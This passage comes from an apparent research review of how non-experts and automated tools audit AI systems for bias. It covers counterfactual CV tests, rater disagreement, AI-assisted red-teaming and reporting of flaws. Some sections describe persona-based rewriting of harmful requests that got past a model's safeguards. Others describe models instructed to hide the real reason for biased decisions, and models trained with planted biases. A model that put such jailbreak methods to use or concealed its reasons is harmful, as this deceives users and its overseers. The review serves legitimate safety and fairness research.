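| Make a name tag, or take a printed one | All non-binary characters made their own; 50% of male ones did | 50 | 276 |
| Visit a tent at a fishing tournament, or join the crowd | 85% of Native American characters visited the tent; 20% of Hispanic ones did | 65 | 278 |
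| Read more of a bedtime book, or turn out the lights | 85% of very conservative characters read on; 40% of liberal ones did | 45 | 306 |

Three of these cases with a gap of 65 points ranked 1st, 29th and 278th. Across all the cases, a larger gap raised priority only for political ideology, and only modestly. The area of life explained 6.4% of the variation, so participants did not simply pick health or work over leisure. They prioritized decisions with higher stakes and cases where every member of a group made the same choice. These factors, together with the size of the gap and the type of group, explained 30% of the variation.

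Paying attention to unanimity is sensible, because splits of 100% against 50% and 75% against 25% have the same gap, but in the first, 20 supposedly different people all behave identically. Some participants also considered how many people a decision would affect. One chose a case about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". An auditor who sorted the cases by gap size would have missed both.

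### When a stereotype looks realistic

The explanations also show how people dismissed some differences. Although participants were told that the characters were simulated, 24 wrote about the choices as traits of real groups. They tended to ask whether group membership was a good reason for the choice and whether the result matched their expectations. Participants complained of stereotyping in 40 explanations and of distorted behaviour in 51. In 28, they considered the difference realistic, and they tended to dismiss such cases.

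In the doorbell case, one participant objected that the AI had made women seem scared of anyone at the door. Another thought it "definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren. Eight people defended a difference by citing a stereotype, and seven rejected a difference because it contradicted one. For example, when male characters phoned a caregiver more often than female ones, one participant called the numbers "really off", saying that women are more attentive to children. These counts come from 451 explanations by 88 people, so they show that some people judge differences by stereotype, but not how common this is among the public.

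Realism is a reasonable test for some purposes. A city that simulates its residents to plan a service may want to reproduce real differences in internet use. An agent acting for one person has much less reason to rely on such averages. American broadband use varies by race, but Alexander and colleagues note that much of the variation shrinks after accounting for income, education and age. An agent that phones a clinic because its user is Native American may be wrong about that user, and may leave them with fewer written records for a later complaint.

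Participants judged cases one pair at a time, which made some patterns almost impossible to see. Making a name tag seems trivial, and one participant found the non-binary characters' choice "believable". But GPT-5.4 also sent all the non-binary characters to a quieter restroom and had 90% of them wait for a private service window. Each choice is plausible alone, but together they portray a varied group as uniformly secretive. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and nobody in the audit was assigned to look for patterns across them.

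Which category people worry about most seems to depend on the decision they are judging. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), raters judged whether software could fairly treat two sentences differently if they differed in gender, race or religion. The raters were less willing to accept different treatment for gender than for race, so people do not always treat gender as the least important category.

An older experiment suggests that even a clear counterfactual probe may not change someone's mind. In *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), 160 online workers judged software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Some workers saw explanations of what would have changed the prediction, which in some cases included the defendant's race. These explanations made the predictions seem much less fair to workers who already thought the software shouldn't use race, but not to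 the third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor. Only about 40 people saw this type of explanation, and the pattern appeared only after the researchers accounted for people's prior views, so the experiment needs repeating with a larger group.

### Finding a bias without understanding the measure

A tester may also misread the numbers. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with FairAware, a dashboard they designed with people who work in human resources (HR). It shows how software that suggests vacancies to job seekers behaves. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases in the data, so they knew which biases were there to find. For example, they gave women two fewer skills on average and made them more likely to have a gap in their employment.

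The dashboard gives four measures of fairness for each group:

- **Group balance** compares how often the software suggests vacancies to the group with how often it does so on average.
- **Impact ratio** divides the group's rate by the rate of the most favoured group. If 7.5% of women and 10% of men get a suggestion, the ratio is 0.75, and a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.
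- **Consistency** is the share of similar candidates who got the same result.
- **What-if fairness** is a counterfactual probe applied to everyone. It gives the share of candidates whose result would change if, say, the software changed their gender.

These measures can disagree when the software relies on a proxy. FairAware's software matches people to jobs by their skills. Women get fewer suggestions because their records list fewer skills, but the what-if measure could still make the software look fair to them.

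Verheyden and colleagues recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, who spent about 17 minutes on tasks with the dashboard. In one task, they chose a characteristic such as age and named the group that the software treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly and only four named the wrong group. Most of the others gave vague answers or named the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group ("women").

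But the participants understood little of what they were reading. Their median score on a test of how the measures worked was 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. These scores did not predict who found the worst-treated group. The dashboard ranks the groups and colours the results like traffic lights, so people could find the right one without knowing what the numbers meant.

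People were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their confidence was more closely related to how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51), although familiarity had little relation to their scores. Even specialists can misinterpret these measures. Verheyden and colleagues define a higher impact ratio as fairer, but when discussing how people might misread it, they describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness.

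HR employees did no better than job seekers, but with 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in test scores. People who correctly identified the worst-treated group had generally spent longer on the task. Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving people more time, but careful people may work more slowly, in which case extra time would help others less.

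Showing people the software's results seems to help them more than showing them the data behind it. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes an experiment in which every happy face in a system's training data was white and every unhappy face was Black. Most people didn't notice the bias. The study's abstract, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), adds that people judged bias by how the system performed, and that Black participants saw more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black. *GLEaN* (2026) tested ways of presenting an image generator's bias to the public. Participants detected substantial bias and trusted AI output less afterwards.

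### Who sees harm

The Black participants' reaction suggests that people notice bias more readily when it targets them. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024). Each of 2,179 American participants rated four pages of image search results on a seven-point scale of harm. Three pages came from searches that earlier research had reported as biased, and the fourth showed flowers or trees.

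The table gives the percentage of each group who rated the biased results as harmful, followed by the percentage of everyone else.

| Search results | Marginalised genders | Marginalised sexual orientations | Marginalised races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors or doctors, all men | 69.1 / 45.2 | 67.1 / 56.5 | 54.9 / 61.6 |
| Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | 41.6 / 23.5 | 47.2 / 27.7 | 27.6 / 35.2 |
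| Babies or chief executives, all white | 74.5 / 56.0 | 75.9 / 61.6 | 62.9 / 66.2 |

Gender and sexual orientation made a clear difference to the ratings, even for results biased against a group other than the rater's own. People who had often experienced discrimination also gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms had no significant effect.

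People from marginalised races, however, were no more likely than white people to see harm in pages of white babies and white chief executives. Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why. It may be partly because they combined all marginalised races into one group, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian participants.

No independent measure of the harm exists, so a higher rating is not necessarily a better judgement. The statistical models also leave out the ratings of flowers and trees, so they can't show whether some people simply rate everything as more harmful. The reasons people gave are more informative. In a sample of 108 explanations for seeing little harm, 47 treated the search as a technical matter in which only relevance counted. Another 31 called the results diverse enough, often because they included several races, and ten said the results reflected society. Someone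 who gives the last reason may have seen the imbalance but disagree that a search engine should correct it.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of gender, income or minority status when 110 people judged 13 public-sector AI systems. Participants read a description of each system, such as one that decides who gets public housing, and rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5. The result may differ partly because participants saw no outputs to compare. A sample of 110 is also much more likely to miss a moderate effect.

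Participants could broadly tell a dangerous use from a mild one, as their ratings rose with the researchers' own ratings of how severe each system's possible harms were. The relationship was weak, since moving from the researchers' least severe rating to their most severe raised participants' predicted score by only 0.56 points. Participants gave the highest average rating to detecting immigration fraud (4.33) and the lowest to optimising renewable energy (3.20).

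People were less thorough in identifying who might be harmed. In 81.5% of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only 51.6% of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually remembered race and national origin, but they named gender in only half of the cases where it was relevant, and parents in 29%. A checklist would probably help. But the researchers' list is an imperfect standard, because any group the researchers had not thought of, such as veterans, counts as a mistake.

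### Error to average out, or information about harm

When testers disagree about a difference, an organiser can combine their answers into one verdict or report each view separately. The best argument for combining them is that individuals make many mistakes, and averaging cancels out those that point in different directions. If 25 testers each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. Researchers have used statistics to correct for careless raters since at least 1979, according to *NUTMEG* (2025).

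FairAware found that confident participants often misunderstood the measures, so organisers might want such a correction. An organiser with 506 cases and the money to investigate only 20 also needs a way to choose which ones. In the atlas, combining thousands of choices revealed preferences that nobody could have seen in a few people's answers.

Averaging people's judgments fails when they share the same mistake. If a common stereotype lowers each tester's chance of judging a case correctly to 40%, the majority of 25 testers will be right only 15% of the time, and adding more testers like them will make the majority even less accurate. This could happen when most people find a stereotyped portrayal of non-binary people believable.

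The opposing view is that disagreement among raters often reveals who is harmed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on language tasks in which raters kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings, and by more than random error could explain. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites evidence that the majority can be systematically wrong about an offensive statement when few raters belong to the group it targets. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination".

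A majority vote on the wedding pictures could hide the objections of the group missing from them. If a panel of 100 people, ten of them gay, lesbian or bisexual, responded at the rates that Kingsley and colleagues found, about 30 would call the pictures harmful. The panel would therefore vote that the pictures were harmless, even though nearly half of its gay, lesbian and bisexual members had called them harmful.

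But a panel of only gay, lesbian and bisexual people would also have voted that the pictures were harmless, by about 53 to 47. People in an affected group are more likely to see a harm, but they still disagree with one another. IndieLabel's testers similarly disagreed about when a slur was acceptable. Keeping every view also means keeping the view that women are naturally more fearful, which is a poor guide for developers.

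Organisers need to know whether people disagree because they hold different views or because they are guessing. Asking the same person the same question twice can help show which. If people contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise; otherwise, it probably reflects their views. The atlas measured agreement only between different people, so its 52.9% could reflect either. Jackson and colleagues' results suggest a mixture. The system being judged explained 11% of the variation in risk ratings, and stable differences between people explained another 33%. The remaining 56% includes both inconsistency and individual reactions to particular systems.

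*NUTMEG* estimates how reliable each rater is while allowing different groups of raters to have different right answers. It rates someone who disagrees with everyone, including their own group, as unreliable, but it keeps disagreements between groups in the data. This protects the views of a minority whose members mostly agree with each other, but it is less useful for a group as divided as the one in the wedding example.

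Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who pass a test of understanding. This makes sense when a group has to choose between fairness measures, because someone who reads a measure backwards could mislead the others. Their results are evidence against doing this when the task is only to find the worst-treated group, because participants with higher scores were no better at it. Using a test could also mean ignoring an applicant who knows how a rule harms her but can't define an impact ratio.

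How to treat disagreement therefore depends on the question. The organiser can settle whether the warehouse model accepts Amina less often than Claire, and should do so by counting more replies. But whether the model should mark down applicants for a gap in employment is partly a question of values. Suppose 15 of 100 testers object to that rule, and 12 of the 15 have taken time off to care for a relative. Reporting only that 85% saw no problem would leave out the views of the people who know most about what the rule does.

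## Can AI systems take over the probing?

A program can send the warehouse model Claire's CV and Amina's thousands of times overnight, keep every other word the same, count the replies and run the right statistical test. This challenges all three views of non-expert probing. If an AI system can also think up the changes to test, affected people lose their main advantage. The critics have less reason to worry about chance when each comparison runs a thousand times. An organiser who controls every input has little need for volunteers to type them in.

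Tests like the price experiments still need volunteers with real accounts. When a language model treats all users alike, it is less clear what people would add to an automated audit. The evidence on automated audits comes from tests that change inputs, while studies of people working with AI help are mostly about red-teaming in general.

### An automated audit, step by step

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated a whole counterfactual audit and ran it on seven language models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. They were looking for hidden biases, meaning features that change a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as a reason. For hiring they had 1,336 CVs, each with a job description, and the audit worked like this:

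1. A program sorts the CVs into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each.
2. An AI reads those 30 CVs and lists features that might sway a biased human reader, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. It does not see the tested model's answers.
3. For each feature, an AI writes two versions of a CV, one with the feature and one without it. Another AI throws out features whose edits also changed something else.
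4. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
5. The program looks at the pairs in which the decision changed. It starts with about 200 pairs and keeps adding more until the result is clear or the CVs run out.
6. An AI reads the explanations and drops any feature that the model cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

The statistical test in step five, called McNemar's test, ignores pairs that got the same decision twice. Suppose the program sends 1,000 pairs and the decision changes in 100 of them. In 65 only the woman gets a yes, and in 35 only the man does. If gender made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, so

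z = (65 − 35) / √(65 + 35) = 3.0

Chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.27% of the time, which would be strong evidence if the audit ran only one test. But if the AI proposed 50 features, the audit divides the usual 5% threshold by 50, to 0.1%, so it would not report this gap of three percentage points. The threshold is even lower for the early batches, to allow for stopping early.

In hiring, the audit found that five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, by roughly three to five points. Researchers had already found both biases by hand. The loan results were less predictable. Three models favoured applicants who wrote better English, and two favoured formal language. One of those two rejected a $73,937 holiday loan when the applicant wrote casually but approved it when the same applicant wrote formally. An expert working through a list of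 protected groups would probably not have tested that.

### Planted biases and false alarms

To check the audit, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in one of the models by instructing it to approve or reject loans based on a single feature. They used 20 features, each in both directions. In 40 tests, the instructions also told the model to hide the real reason. The audit found 34 of these hidden biases (85%) and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because the AI that reads the explanations wrongly counted related words as an admission of the bias.

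This was easier than a real audit in two ways. The researchers instructed the model *always* to approve or reject based on the feature, so the planted biases were far stronger than gaps of a few points. They also chose the 20 features from those their software had already proposed. We can therefore infer very little from the 85% about biases that the AI would never suggest, which are the ones affected people might be most useful for finding.

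In the other 40 tests, the model stated its bias openly, and the audit never reported one of these biases as hidden. This result is reassuring about step six, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because all 40 biases were real. As in the test of the CEB prototype, the tests included no unbiased model for comparison.

In theory, the strict threshold means each audit has at most a 5% risk of producing any false alarms by chance. It doesn't protect against badly made edits, which would cause the same error in every repeat. The check in step three removed 42% of the proposed features, but some faulty edits still got through. When the AI added fluent Spanish to one CV, it also added experience of translating documents, which an employer might reasonably value in any applicant.

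The staffing company ManpowerGroup is working on the same problem. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that writing matched CVs by hand is too slow for software that companies keep retraining, but that an AI writing them may accidentally change how qualified a candidate seems. Their system first writes CVs with no sign of the candidate's group, then adds one signal at a time. They also recommend scoring the CVs with a different family of models from the one that wrote them, in case a model prefers its own style. In a demonstration with 100 candidates, one of the borderline warnings concerned the CVs with no group signal. An auditor who had tested only the altered versions might have attributed the warning to the group signal.

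An automated audit can also miss biases, so a feature's absence from its report is weak evidence that the model ignores that feature. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that an audit of 1,600 pairs, with the decision changing in a fifth of them, has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.6 points at a significance threshold of 0.1%. It would usually miss a two-point gap like the racial one in GPT-3.5-turbo. They also ran the loan audit five times on one model. All five runs reported a gender bias, but only two reported a bias towards ethnic minorities.

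### An agent that chooses its own tests

An auditing agent chooses each test based on the last answer, as a person would. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave such an agent 163 versions of a language model that they had trained to make biased medical decisions. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, others aggressive treatment for young patients, and others low doses for Asian patients.

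For each model, the agent first saw ten cases with the model's answers. Three involved the kind of patient that triggered the bias, two had the patient's demographic feature swapped, and five were ordinary. The agent then had 15 turns to question the model or write its own cases, after which it described any bias it had found. Another AI scored the description from 1 to 5.

The agent did best on race and worst on age. The models also mentioned the patient's race most often, in 79% of the biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and only 9% for age. Changing a single feature should help most when a model leaves the real reason out of its explanation, but the agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so it could have tested much more.

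The agent could also fixate on a wrong idea. In one audit, Wang and colleagues gave it a tool that alters a model's internal activity to encourage honesty. The altered model referred to lithium, a drug the case had not mentioned. The agent concluded that the bias involved bipolar disorder, spent all its turns in one attempt on that theory and never tested the patient's age. Every model in the study had a planted bias, so these results don't provide a false-alarm rate either.

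### Seventy-one testers and a shopping assistant

Park and colleagues gave testers AI help instead of replacing them. In their Human-Agent Audit Collaboration study, from September 2026, 71 students on one university course looked for faults in an AI shopping assistant. Most had never done any red-teaming. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first.

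One agent suggested messages, such as a question about which supplements a mother who couldn't afford her medication could take. A second read the conversation and labelled any failure with its type and severity, and a third drafted the report. The students could change or ignore all of the agents' output.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, averaged over students | 4.0% | 14.2% |
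| Successful tests in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tested per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Tests rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled with help. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success in either session.

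With AI's help, individual students also explored more widely. More of them tried the rarer strategies, and the median number of students using each strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. The group's overall range did not grow, because together the students had already tried every strategy and covered every type of failure without AI. The help could therefore matter a great deal to an organiser with five testers, but much less to one with 500.

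The increase is hard to interpret because the students decided whether their own tests had succeeded. In the session with help, the second agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 tests, which may have persuaded students to count replies as failures when they would otherwise have accepted them. Even the messages students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in that session, compared with 4.4% without help. Some students said they had learned from the suggested messages, so better testing could explain this, but so could a greater readiness to see failures. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from.

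#### Accepting the AI's answer

The students rarely changed what the AI had written. They chose the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of the 275 flagged tests (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without edits.

The students seem to have left the AI's labels in place by default, rather than because they agreed with them. They counted only 51 tests as successful, so in at least 213 cases they kept the AI's label for a failure without counting the test as a success. One student recalled writing more personal reports when working alone, and said of the session with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

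The suggested messages left more of the thinking to the students. Twenty-four students said the suggestions led them to consider tests they might not have thought of, while 21 students used none of the suggestions. Six described getting stuck in the AI's style.

Little of this evidence concerns changed inputs. Sending two requests that differ only in something about the customer was one of about a dozen strategies, and the version the students used was built mainly for single messages.

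#### What four practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues then showed the students' results to four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail and interviewed them. The evaluators wanted to know how much testing had produced each finding, including the attempts that had not exposed a failure. The number of attempts matters because ten failures in 12 attempts call for a different response from ten in 1,000.

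They also disagreed about where to start, so a single ranking of the findings would not have suited all four. One looked first at the most common type of failure and another at the most severe. A third would pass along any privacy or fairness problem, however rare. The fourth opened the tests that compared different kinds of customers and asked who the testers had been.

Practitioners also wanted to be able to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair. This requires a record of every message and of the versions of both the shopping assistant and the auditing agents. If a new version of the failure detector flags fewer replies, the assistant may seem to have improved when only the detector has changed. The practitioners therefore wanted to test the auditing agents too. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Practitioners asked how recent the agents'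 attack strategies were and whether the agents' suggestions had become repetitive.

### Suggesting whom to imitate and what to look for

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked an AI to rewrite harmful requests from the point of view of a persona, an invented person with a background and motives. They compared this approach with an existing automated method on six language models.

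| Method | Average success rate | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, no persona | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| AI-generated red-teaming experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| AI-generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

When the AI imitated ordinary users, its prompts had the most varied wording, but hardly any more of its attacks succeeded. The variety score only measures how rarely the prompts repeat one another's words, so it can't show whether the AI knows what a nurse or a Hawaiian teacher knows. Deng and colleagues say the personas fall far short of real experience and can be stereotypical.

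They then asked 11 professionals to write personas. Ten described themselves, and all 11 were surprised by the prompts the AI produced from their descriptions. One wrote about a product designer. The AI turned this into a request for a speech undermining the needs of disabled people, and the request got past the model's safeguards. The professionals pushed less hard when the persona was "I" than when it was an invented character. All of them already tested AI for a living, so it's unclear whether personas would help a beginner.

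A persona is also a poor counterfactual probe by itself, because it changes the tone, the setting and the reason for asking at once. A tester could use a persona to get an idea for a test, then write two requests that differ only in the person's occupation.

*Vipera*, the tool for auditing image generators, displays the objects and features in a batch of pictures as a diagram, while an AI suggests new prompts and things to check. Its 24 testers found the work less demanding on average when they had both the diagram and the AI's suggestions, but all of them had auditing experience, and four were experts.

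An AI that labels pictures also makes mistakes. One auditor the designers interviewed estimated that such tools are about 90% accurate. Suppose women appear in 50% of one set of pictures and 20% of another, and the AI gets the gender wrong in one picture out of ten. It will label about 50% and 26% of the pictures as showing women, so the measured gap will be 24 points instead of 30. Labeling more pictures won't correct this error, but checking a sample by hand would reveal it.

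### People propose, software repeats, people judge

These results suggest a way to divide the work of auditing the warehouse model. Applicants and staff would propose the changes that matter, software would make the matched CVs and repeat the test, and people would decide whether a difference is harmful. The evidence is strongest for the software's part, provided that somebody checks the edits and includes a comparison in which nothing important changes.

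Researchers have only partly tested the idea that people should propose the changes. Community testers have suggested things that experts had overlooked, as Kayden did with the tennis player. But none of the studies above compared affected people's suggestions with an AI's list for the same model. Arcuschin and colleagues' software accepts human suggestions, but in their study the researchers supplied these themselves. After the audit showed that one model favoured Spanish speakers, they added French, German and Mandarin to see whether any second language would have the same effect. Spanish had the largest early effect in three of four models, although none of the four languages passed the full test.

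Including people's suggestions would barely reduce the audit's ability to detect a bias. If an AI proposes 100 features and applicants add ten, the threshold for each feature falls from 0.05% to about 0.045%. Asking applicants would probably be worthwhile even if only one of their ten suggestions turned out to matter.

The assumption that people will judge the results well is weaker. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to users to decide which detected features are unfair, but the students in Park and colleagues' study show how easily a person with the final say can end up approving what the AI wrote. Asking testers for their own verdict before showing them the AI's might help and would be easy to try.

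Software can at least reduce the number of cases that people have to read. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) scores each candidate twice, the second time with details such as sex, race and age reset, and ranks the decisions by how far the score moves. In a test on census records standing in for job applications, reviewing the top 5% of decisions uncovered 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. But Barach counts a candidate as harmed if resetting those details would reverse the rejection, so the test shows that the software can rank cases by its own definition of harm, not whether human reviewers would agree with that definition.

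A direct test of the whole arrangement would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant several biases in some copies of the warehouse model and none in others. Job applicants, an AI, and applicants working with the AI would each propose the same number of changes, and the same software would run them. People who didn't know which copies were biased would then judge the results, some with the AI's assessment and some without it. The biased copies would show who proposes the most useful changes, and the unbiased ones would give a false-alarm rate.

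## Do the findings lead to repairs, and who bears the cost?

A finding helps applicants like Amina only if the warehouse company acts on it. The company has to repeat the test, find the cause, decide that the problem is worth fixing, change the system and test again. Researchers know much more about how people find faults than about what happens after they report them. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about user testing and red-teaming in general, and none of it follows a changed-input finding through to a repair.

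### How a few screenshots fail at each step

Suppose a tester sends the company three screenshots, each showing a pair in which the model accepted Claire's CV and rejected Amina's. Suppose the bias is real, with true acceptance rates of 60% for Claire and 50% for Amina.

An engineer first tries to reproduce the result. A new pair will show yes for Claire and no for Amina only 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), so a single attempt will usually fail. A tester can also get screenshots like this from a model that isn't biased. If the model accepted each CV 55% of the time, about one pair in four would still show this pattern, and someone who tried 12 pairs could expect three such screenshots. The engineer therefore needs to know how many pairs the tester tried, as did the practitioners who reviewed the shopping-assistant audits.

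The engineer also has to run the same system as the tester. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts in *FLARE-AI*. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model, its version, the tester's location and how the tester had accessed the model. People can use Anthropic's Claude, for example, through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

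Next, the company has to find the cause. If it built its CV screener on another firm's language model, the fault could lie in that model or in the warehouse company's own instructions. The screenshots show only the final answers, so they can't identify which. An engineer could send the same CVs to the underlying model with a plain instruction, then add the company's instructions back one at a time. Other developers' models may have the same fault, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

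Somebody then has to put the problem ahead of other work, and three screenshots don't show how many people it affects. If 1,000 people with names like Amina's apply each year, a ten-point gap means about 100 fewer interviews for them. A manager can use that figure to compare this problem with others.

A repair can fix only the problem shown in the screenshots. If the company removes names from CVs, Claire's and Amina's versions become identical, so any test that swaps names will find no difference. But the model could still respond to other clues, such as the differences in wording between men's and women's CVs in the Bocconi study.

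The company would learn very little from a retest that uses only the three original pairs. An unrepaired model would favour Claire in at least one of the three pairs 66% of the time, and a repaired model that accepted both CVs at a rate of 55% would still favour her in at least one pair 57% of the time. With 400 runs of each version of the CV, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about seven percentage points either way. A measured gap of zero would then rule out the original ten-point bias, but not a five-point one.

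### Inside companies that invite users to test

In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners, from nine technology companies, who had all asked users to look for harmful behaviour in their AI products. Eleven also joined design sessions, where they reworked a draft report form and two plans for organising tests, one led by developers and one by users. The practitioners all worked in the US and cared about the problem, so other companies may well handle users' reports worse.

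All 12 had trouble recruiting the people they wanted. Half relied heavily on personal contacts or existing users, which left out communities that their teams didn't already know. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to recruit Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree over the sea's name. Another team tried to work out which combinations of identities mattered but struggled with the number of categories.

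Practitioners also had to decide how much to tell their testers. Eight wanted better ways to explain the task, while six worried that detailed guidance would make users think like the company's own staff. One who worked on image search noticed that users don't always try small changes to a query and wanted to encourage them to. Such a change is close to a counterfactual probe, and encouraging it might ease both concerns, because a tool can prompt people to change one word and let them choose which.

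All 12 practitioners found the reports they received hard to combine, partly because a lone dissenter may be the only person who recognises a harm. Yet all 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. When one practitioner was asked what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, they could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive".

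Another practitioner found, by contrast, that users' bad experiences moved business owners more than graphs did. A good report of a probe can include both the ten-point gap, to answer the manager's question about numbers, and Amina's account of how a rejection affects her, to show why the gap matters.

Some obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the reports. Six practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity. One recalled users who had looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of telling the company. Another said the draft report "would be extremely useful if it only goes to us".

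Eight said companies would realistically prioritise some users' problems over others'. One expected the business team to put researchers from a major institute ahead of a single user from a community college because the researchers had more "yelling power". Another needed large-scale evidence of a problem to get resources for testing with marginalised communities, but couldn't collect that evidence without those resources.

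Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, report similar difficulties from interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after a product's release, partly because testing did not start from users' needs. Ren and colleagues attribute these problems largely to resistance and inertia within organisations.

### Many tools for measuring, few for what follows

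In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it, and classified 390 tools, including checklists and guides as well as software.

| Purpose | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Campaigning for change | 13 |
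| Getting access to companies' models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools have several purposes. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that tools for evaluation outnumber those for discovering harms, communicating results and campaigning by six to one. But they count tools for setting standards as evaluation, and most of these are statements of principle or checklists. If only the 116 performance tools count, the ratio is two to one. Their search was mostly in English and ended in September 2023.

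Tools for the later stages are still scarce, and only two helped auditors explain their results to a wider audience. In an earlier survey that Ojewale and colleagues cite, over 65% of AI auditors said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Ojewale and colleagues think tool developers have neglected the later stages because this work has the least funding, is the least understood and depends on knowing a particular community. A campaign about the warehouse company's model, for example, has to start with the people it rejects, whereas one program can calculate an impact ratio for any hiring model.

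Community findings can also fail to reach the standard tests that developers run on each new model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming prompt collections. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with specialists from other fields. Several recognized that they lacked outside expertise. One said only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

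Another interviewee, based in Israel, had asked people about social stigmas and read research on them, but his team kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US. That would probably exclude a prejudice specific to Vietnam or South Korea. If a standard test never covers a fault, the fault can return unnoticed in the next version of a model. But 15 of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence of how companies' own red teams work.

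### What testing costs the testers

All 12 practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues paid their testers. Payment is simple when a company sets fixed tasks, but five practitioners didn't know how to pay people for exploring or discussing a system. One team considered paying for good feedback but dropped the idea because it couldn't define what counted as good.

Contests avoid this problem by paying only for results, so testers risk earning nothing. At DEF CON's 2024 event, prizes averaged about $15 per participant. If no prize was smaller than $50, at least 347 of the 495 participants won nothing. People who test on their own initiative, like the women who changed their LinkedIn profiles, are usually unpaid.

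Testers who have experienced a prejudice may be best at getting a model to express it, but they then have to read what the model writes about them. The South Korean testers who had faced prejudice over their universities found this stressful. Deng and colleagues compare such work with content moderation, in which people can suffer lasting psychological harm from reading and watching abuse. They did not measure this risk among testers, but they say researchers should study it.

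Repeating a test makes a finding more convincing but also exposes people to more degrading replies. An organiser could use software to run the repeats and split the reading among several paid graders, so that the person who found a degrading reply wouldn't have to read 50 versions of it.

Testers can also lose access to the system they are testing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data users had donated. According to Ojewale and colleagues, Facebook implied that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, then backtracked when the commission called the statement inaccurate. AI developers can also suspend testers' accounts, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* noted in 2024 that testers often had no formal way to appeal. Losing an account matters most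 to people who need it for other work.

Some of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, for breaking a website's terms of service. A journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch one tool "insane". Auditors who test a live hiring system could face this problem, because the company's terms may forbid invented applicants like Amina Yusuf.

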